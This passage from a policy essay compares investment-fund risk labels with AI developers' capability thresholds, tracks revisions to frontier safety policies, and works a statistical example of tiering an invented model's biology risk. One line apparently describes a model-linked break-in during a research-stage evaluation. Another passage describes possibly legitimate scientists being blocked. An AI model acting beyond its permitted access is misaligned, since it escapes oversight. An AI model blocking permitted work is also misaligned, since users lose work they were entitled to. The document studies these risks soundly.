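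Denmark repealed the labels from January 1, 2023, according to RegAlert's *Order on the Repeal of the Order on Risk Labeling* (2022). The official reason was mainly to make Danish rules for investment advisers use the same terms as EU law. Those rules used the labels' three colors to decide which exams advisers had to pass, and in 2021 the financial regulator proposed replacing the colors with the EU's terms, "complex" and "non-complex." Its consultation letter, *Høring over bekendtgørelse om krav til ansatte, der yder investeringsrådgivning*, gives this reason and cites no evidence on whether savers understood the colors. NJORD Law's *Asset Management Update* describes the end of the labels as a consequence of the new rules for advisers.

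The new terms don't measure the same thing as the old labels. The industry association Finans Danmark (2021) pointed out that some yellow products would become "complex." But an ordinary listed share is non-complex under EU law, even though it can lose all its value. The EU's key information document doesn't cover ordinary shares either, so Danish savers seem to have lost a risk label for shares without getting a replacement.

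Danish funds switched from the SRRI to the SRI on the same day. According to Finanstilsynet's *Ny PRIIPs risikomærkning af investeringsprodukter til detailkunder* (2022), up to 90% of them would fall by one or two risk classes. A share fund with a volatility of 16% would move from class 6 to class 4. The regulator compared the change to giving a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit and told investors not to buy riskier funds just because the numbers had dropped.

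The advice was right, but the comparison understates how easily the new scale can mislead. A weather report normally gives its unit, but both of these scores run from 1 to 7 in a similar row of boxes, so a saver comparing last year's document with this year's would see only that the risk had apparently gone down.

### Higher numbers in the UK

For British savers, most changes will be to higher risk scores. Funds Europe's *Why CCI will push more funds into higher risk categories* (2026) compares the SRRI, SRI and CCI scores of more than 15,000 share classes with at least ten years of history. It finds that share classes with an SRRI above 5 typically score at least one point higher on the CCI scale, and sometimes two. Bond funds change less. Share classes that went from 6 to 8 were especially likely to have "China" or "Latin" in their names.

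The article is sponsored content by RiskConcile, which advises fund managers to prepare for the change and sells them compliance services. But readers can check the direction of the change in scores from the published bands. At any volatility, the CCI score is at least as high as the SRRI score, and above 16% it is always higher. The ten-year window pushes scores up further, because in 2026 it still includes the Covid crash, which the five-year window leaves out.

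A higher number doesn't necessarily look riskier, though. A fund with a volatility of 18% goes from 6 out of 7 to 7 out of 10. Its score rises by one, but it is now three steps from the top of the scale instead of one. Some savers will think the fund has become riskier and others that it has become safer.

### How AI developers have revised their thresholds

AI developers have revised their own scales many times. The table lists the main changes to three companies' policies since 2023. Its sources are Anthropic's public version log, Stelling and colleagues' comparison of framework versions, and the policies themselves.

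| Version | What changed | How close the models were | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Dropped: a separate threshold for autonomous replication. Loosened: evaluations every six months, not three | All models still had the lower ASL-2 safeguards | For the interval, to avoid rushed tests |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Added: help for state weapons programs. Split: the AI research threshold, into automating entry-level work and dramatically speeding up progress | Two months before the first ASL-3 model | To clarify what would require more than ASL-3 |
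| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Dropped: the Low and Medium levels, and persuasion as a tracked risk | Several models were at Medium for persuasion, one level below High | Other company policies would cover persuasion |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Lowered: ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Eight days before the first ASL-3 model | Described as a minor revision |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Reworded: "2x" faster AI research became "substantially" faster. Merged: two cyber thresholds. Added: harmful manipulation | Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early alert for cyber | No clear reason for the vaguer wording |
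| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped: the promise to pause alone if safeguards fell short | Two weeks after Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out the AI research threshold | Levels were ambiguous, and one company couldn't meet the strictest safeguards |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Reworded: what counts as doubling the pace of AI progress | About three months before models that METR thought might have crossed an early warning threshold | Readers found the old wording unclear |
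| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Reworded: the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic named no model | To match the threat more closely |

Critics suspect that companies move their thresholds when a model gets close to them. The companies reply that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew how to measure them. The direction of the change is more informative than its timing. Timing can't settle the dispute, because a developer is most likely to discover that a definition is vague when it first applies it to a borderline model.

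The example of biological risk supports the companies' reply. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and its results were ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such a study ends, and no honest rewording of the threshold would have fixed that.

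The doubling threshold is less clear-cut because the February text could have meant twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose progress, which is probably harder to double. Suppose progress depends equally on research work and computing power, so that its pace is proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling researchers' productivity without adding computing power would then raise the pace by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Anthropic said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, and progress may well be what it had always meant. But under the productivity reading, it would probably have crossed the threshold earlier.

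Two changes fit the critics' charge better. Days before Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, it made the standard easier to meet by removing sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. Google DeepMind replaced a number that outsiders could have asked about with a word they can't check. Google DeepMind may have had good reasons, but Stelling and colleagues note that without a change log, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or weakened a commitment.

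The best evidence against the charge came later in 2026, when two developers announced that they had reached a threshold or might have. OpenAI treated Astra as Critical under definitions it had published in April 2025. Anthropic went further, saying in a November 10 stock market filing that it had met its doubling threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have waited for a clearer crossing or revised the wording again.

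By then, however, crossing a threshold committed Anthropic to less. In its February rewrite, the company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and left the most demanding safeguards as industry-wide recommendations. xAI made a similar change between its February and August 2025 frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that it had changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and removed a promise of outside testing of its safeguards. Because a company can reduce the duties attached to a threshold without moving the threshold, anyone checking for weaker standards should compare both the thresholds and the duties across versions.

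Anthropic at least explained the change at length. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better, on balance, than commitments a company won't keep, but adds that the result depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. That seems fair, although the change also had a drawback. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who helped METR develop the original idea explains that one goal was to force companies to work urgently on safeguards. A deadline does this less well if the company can remove the penalty for missing it.

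### When to assign the tier

A fund needs its risk score before its first sale, because no one can lose money on it until then. An AI model can do harm well before release. OpenAI's November 2026 rules therefore require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Anthropic's August risk report also describes a review before internal deployment.

Even a review before staff use the model can come too late, since the break-in at Hugging Face began during an evaluation at the research stage. OpenAI now keeps frontier training off the live internet, but deciding how strong that isolation should be also requires an estimate of what the model can do. Caputo and colleagues recommend assigning a provisional tier before training begins, which would supply that estimate. The developer could then update the tier at each review and apply stricter rules in the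 meantime if the evidence is unclear.

Reviewers also need time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The essay also proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. METR's November review would have come too late for either deadline, so outside evaluators would have to start earlier or work faster for their findings to affect the decision to use a model this way.

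Developers should keep reviewing a model's tier after release. Training a model further, or giving it new tools or wider access, is like changing a fund's strategy, and the developer should reclassify the model at once. A model that hasn't changed also needs regular reviews, because users may find better ways to bring out its abilities. Anthropic lengthened its review interval from three months to six after finishing one round of tests three days late. It said the change would improve the tests, but a newly discovered ability could also go unassessed for longer.

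### What to put in a public change record

Anthropic's version log is a good start. It gives dates and short reasons for changes, and links to marked-up copies of many of the policies. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) goes further by keeping the old text of each safety goal after the company completes or significantly changes the goal. For example, it shows that in February 2026 the company set a goal for internal attack testing with a deadline of January 1, 2027, and completed it on October 6, 2026.

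A record of changes to tiers needs more than this, because readers also have to know which models a change affected. The April 2026 change to the doubling threshold shows what would be missing:

| What the record should contain | Entry for the April 2026 change |
|---|---|
| Old wording | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| What the new wording means | Progress in overall AI capabilities doubles; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
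| Date | April 2, 2026 |
| Reason | Readers had pointed out that the old text was unclear |
| Change in the developer's duties | None described |
| Closest model and its test results | Not in the log |
| Tier of each current model under the old and new wording | Not in the log |
| Who approved the change and who objected | Not in the log |

The comparison of old and new tiers is the most valuable entry. If every model keeps its tier, the developer has probably only clarified the text, but if the most capable model drops a tier on the day of the change, the developer owes the public a much better explanation. If publishing details about an unreleased model would be dangerous, an outside evaluator could confirm the comparison without disclosing them.

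The record should list changes to individual models in a separate table, much like India's, with each model's tier at the start and end of the year and the number of changes. It should also give the cause of each change: new training or tools, new evidence about the same model, or a new scale. The label could include the year of the scale, such as "Cyberattacks: 3 out of 4 (2027 scale)," and show the old tier beside the new one for the first year. Developers should keep the underlying test results for at least five years, as European fund managers do with their calculations, so that an evaluator can apply an old threshold to a new model and see whether the tier would have been different.

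## A worked example of a tier for one AI model

Suppose a company has trained a model called Alder and must decide how dangerous it is in biology. Alder, its developer and its test results are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real model.

The company's policy has three levels. Level 3, the highest, is for models that could guide people with basic training through the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. The testers can't measure that directly, so they give the model 40 troubleshooting problems like those that come up in a virology lab. Level 3 begins at 50% success, a threshold the company chose after estimating the expected harm. Alder solves 18 of the 40 problems, or 45%.

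The company wrote down the boundary, and the rule for applying it, before anyone ran the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which scores would "rule out" a dangerous ability and whether they chose those scores in advance. But in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the standard with real reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none gave concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

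### What 18 out of 40 can show

Alder's score is below 50%, but the 40 problems are only a sample of those the testers could have set. With a different sample, Alder might have solved 15 or 21. A confidence interval shows how much the score could be off through luck of this kind. The Wilson interval, a common choice for small samples, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of problems solved, n is the number of problems, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Alder:

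(0.498 ± 0.161) / 1.096 = 31% to 60%

If the testers drew many sets of 40 problems and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain Alder's true success rate.

The textbook interval leaves out the terms with z² and gives almost the same answer here, 30% to 60%. The difference matters near 0% and 100%. If a model failed all 40 problems, the textbook interval would run from 0% to 0%, as if the testers had proved that the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval would run up to 9%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) explains that the Wilson method in effect adds observations to the sample, about two successes and two failures for a 95% interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small AI tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, textbook intervals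 that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

Under the company's rule, a model stays below level 3 only if its whole interval is below 50%. Alder's interval reaches 60%, so Alder goes into level 3. It would have stayed below level 3 if it had solved 13 problems or fewer, because the upper end of the interval is 48% with 13 solved and 50.5% with 14.

The interval rule makes the company less likely to place a model in too low a level, though it may seem strict for a score of 45%. If the company compared only the score with the boundary, a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would have a 44% chance of staying out of level 3. The interval rule cuts that chance to about 2%. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) finds the same pattern in manufacturing, where a process exactly at the quality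 threshold passes about half the time. Rules based on confidence bounds approve fewer bad processes, but they require a wider margin when the sample is small.

### A trial that points the other way

The company also runs a laboratory trial in which 160 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work, half with Alder and half with only the internet. Six of the 80 with Alder finish, compared with five of the other 80. This looks like good evidence that Alder belongs in a lower level.

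Real studies have disagreed in much the same way. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices do the physical work over eight weeks. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

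Alder's trial is too small to rule out a dangerous effect. The difference between the groups is about one percentage point, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 10, and the company had decided beforehand that a gain of 5 points would be dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Researchers should instead test whether the effect falls within limits they set in advance, with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry them. Alder would need more than 500 people in each group to do that.

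The trial therefore doesn't lower Alder's level. A large trial that excluded a 5-point gain would be a good reason to reconsider the level, because it would measure the danger more directly than the 40 problems do.

### More effort and an outside check

Alder had one attempt at each problem and a limited computing budget. To see how much these limits held it back, the testers pick 10 of its 22 failures at random and give it ten times the budget. Alder solves two of the 10. If it solved the same share of the other 12, its total would rise to about 22 of 40, or 55%.

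This adjustment is rough, since two successes out of ten could easily have been one or four, so the company uses it only to raise a level. For Alder, the adjustment moves the best estimate of its ability from just below the boundary to just above it. Level 3, which was already possible, now looks likely.

The same concern has come up with a real model. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that it did not meet the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees that this is likely but questions the effort put into one of the automated tests. It estimates that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources the model had.

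Next, an outside evaluator with full access rereads Alder's answers. The evaluator agrees with the score but notices that the testers never gave Alder specialist biology software, which a real user could install. The company can't test Alder with this software before its deadline, so it has to disclose the gap on the label.

Small corrections matter most near the pass mark. If Alder had solved 13 problems and the evaluator had accepted one more answer, Alder would have moved up to level 3. The evaluator should also check the format of the test, because an easier format can hide an improvement between models. Reed and colleagues point out that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI used a version of a virology test with a single correct choice. On a harder version that required every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

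Outside checks can also reveal how little evidence a decision rests on. The critique of the Mythos 5.1 decision notes that fewer than ten experts may have done the most important tests, and that only three assessed whether the model could help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of those risks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for the models.

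### Two labels for the same result

A company that compared only the score with the boundary could publish this label:

> Alder scored 45%, below our 50% threshold for dangerous biological capability. In a laboratory trial, people who used Alder did not do significantly better than people who used only the internet.

Each number is correct, but readers would probably think Alder had passed two safety tests. The label doesn't show that a couple more right answers would have put Alder at the limit, or that the trial was too small to find a dangerous effect. It also leaves out the retests and the missing software. Many readers would take "significantly" in its everyday sense and conclude that Alder hardly helps.

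An honest label could read:

> We rate Alder 3 out of 3 for biological weapons on the 2026 scale, where 3 is the most dangerous. Without safeguards, Alder may be able to guide people with basic training through the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. Alder solved 18 of 40 test problems. Level 3 starts at 20, and with so few problems we can't tell whether Alder is really above or below it. When we gave it more computing time on 10 problems it had failed, it solved 2. A trial with 160 people was too small to rule out a dangerous amount of help. We did not test Alder with specialist biology software. An outside evaluator agreed with this level. We will review it by March 1, 2027, or sooner if Alder gets new tools or training.

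The honest label is about three times as long as the other, and many people will read only its first two sentences. Those sentences give the level and the harm, which are the most important information. The company should test the label on readers, since they could take "may be able to" as more or less certain than the evidence supports.

### What should trigger a new review

The tier should be reviewed before the March date if the model gets new tools or training, or if conditions outside the company change. Caputo and colleagues give the examples of a skilled new malicious group and a new jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards). They also suggest grouping similar older models and retesting one from each group, so that a developer doesn't have to retest every model it has released.

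The policy should set a deadline for acting on such events. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analyzed. Protections can start sooner, as they did when OpenAI restricted Astra.

A failed safeguard should also trigger a review that includes earlier ratings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic found that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" because the original assessment had not considered these platforms. If something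 similar happened with Alder, the company should correct the old label as well as issue a new one.

### What caution costs

The interval rule wrongly puts many models in level 3. A model with a true success rate of 35%, well below the boundary, has only a 44% chance of solving 13 or fewer of the 40 problems, so it would end up in level 3 more than half the time.

Safety margins also add up. If the policy compensated for weak elicitation by adding four successes to every score, a model would have to solve nine or fewer problems to stay out of level 3. Even a model with a true success rate of 25% would then be placed in level 3 more often than not.

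A false alarm can mean months of extra security and a late or restricted release. Companies have already accepted costs like these, although nobody can yet say how many of the restrictions were necessary:

- OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).
- Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
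- Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on new protections. The delay could grow if progress is too slow, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This was a general precaution, not the result of a tier.

Users can also lose out. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted several cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could help someone develop weapons. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) notes that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. If it was, those scientists lost a useful tool with no gain in safety. Such losses are hard to count because nobody knows which discoveries a blocked researcher would have made. The Frontier Model Forum explains that capability thresholds were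 partly meant to avoid imposing safeguards too early. A rule that treats a threshold as crossed whenever there is doubt gives up some of that benefit.

The other drawback is that the top level gets crowded. Suppose ten companies test their models this way, and five of the models have a true rate of 35% and five have 60%. On average, about eight of the ten will land in level 3. A reader who sees eight models with the same rating learns little about any of them, much like a saver comparing Indian share funds that are all labelled "Very High" risk.

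Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, so this threshold no longer separates them. Its most concrete task-based tests have also stopped detecting improvements, according to Axios, so they can't separate the strongest models either.

When many models share a risk level, a label can distinguish those that clearly crossed the threshold from those that couldn't be shown to fall below it. Anthropic's August report raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" to reflect uncertainty, but said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The word "low" alone doesn't show why the rating changed.

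Some false alarms are worth accepting when the possible harm is a pandemic, but not those that a better test would prevent.

### From 40 problems to 400

Suppose the company writes 360 more problems and Alder again solves 45%, or 180 of 400. The interval shrinks to between 40.2% and 49.9%. All of it is now below 50%, so on this test alone Alder stays out of level 3, but one more success would have pushed the upper end over 50%.

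| Result | 95% interval | Level on this test alone |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 40 | 20% to 48% | Below 3 |
| 14 of 40 | 22% to 50.5% | 3 |
| 18 of 40 | 31% to 60% | 3 |
| 180 of 400 | 40.2% to 49.9% | Below 3 |
| 180 of 400, in related groups of ten | 38% to 52% | 3 |

The larger test also removes most of the false alarms. A model with a true rate of 35% would almost always stay out of level 3, and the ten companies would have about five models there instead of eight.

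The last row of the table shows what can go wrong. Good test problems are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 labeled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. A company might therefore save money by writing ten versions of each of its original 40 problems. But a model that solves one version is more likely to solve the others, so the 400 results aren't independent. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, they carry about as much information as:

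400 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 210 independent problems

With this correction, the interval reaches 52% and Alder is back in level 3.

Testing on more problems also can't make up for weak elicitation. If a bigger budget again let Alder solve a fifth of the problems it had failed, its total would rise to about 224 of 400, or 56%. Alder therefore stays in level 3 after all.

The company's 400 problems also aren't enough for every purpose. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes putting a bound on one model's success rate from the harder task of detecting a difference between two models. Testers would need about 1,560 independent problems per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 45% success rate from a 50% one, though fewer if both models tried the same problems. The company could use its 400 problems to place Alder on the scale, but it shouldn't claim from them that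 a successor with a slightly lower score is safer.

### A checklist for an existing scheme

Anyone judging a scheme already in use can ask the questions below. Each comes from a failure described in an earlier section.

| Question | The failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Does the measure cover dangers that haven't yet shown up in the data? | A British saver moved to a property fund rated 3, and the manager suspended it two days later. |
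| Can an outsider check whether a model has crossed the boundary? | Google DeepMind replaced "2x" faster research with "substantially" faster. |
| What happens when the result is too close to call? | Anthropic told the public that its speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, while its private report called a crossing plausible. |
| Do outsiders see the evidence itself, or only the developer's summary? | Morningstar relied on a survey of bond funds, and many looked safer than their holdings. |
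| Do the duties grow as the danger grows within a tier? | Israeli funds with a warning mark went on to buy more junk bonds. |
| Does the name show which end of the scale is dangerous? | "AI Safety Level 3" sounds safer than level 2. |
| Has anyone tested whether the label helps readers choose? | Only about 25% of people in a European test chose the better product for someone who might need the money early. |
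| Does the top tier still separate the models in it? | India's "Very High" label covers both steady and volatile share funds. |
| Can readers tell a change in the model from a change in the scale? | Up to 90% of Danish funds were due to drop one or two classes when the scale changed. |
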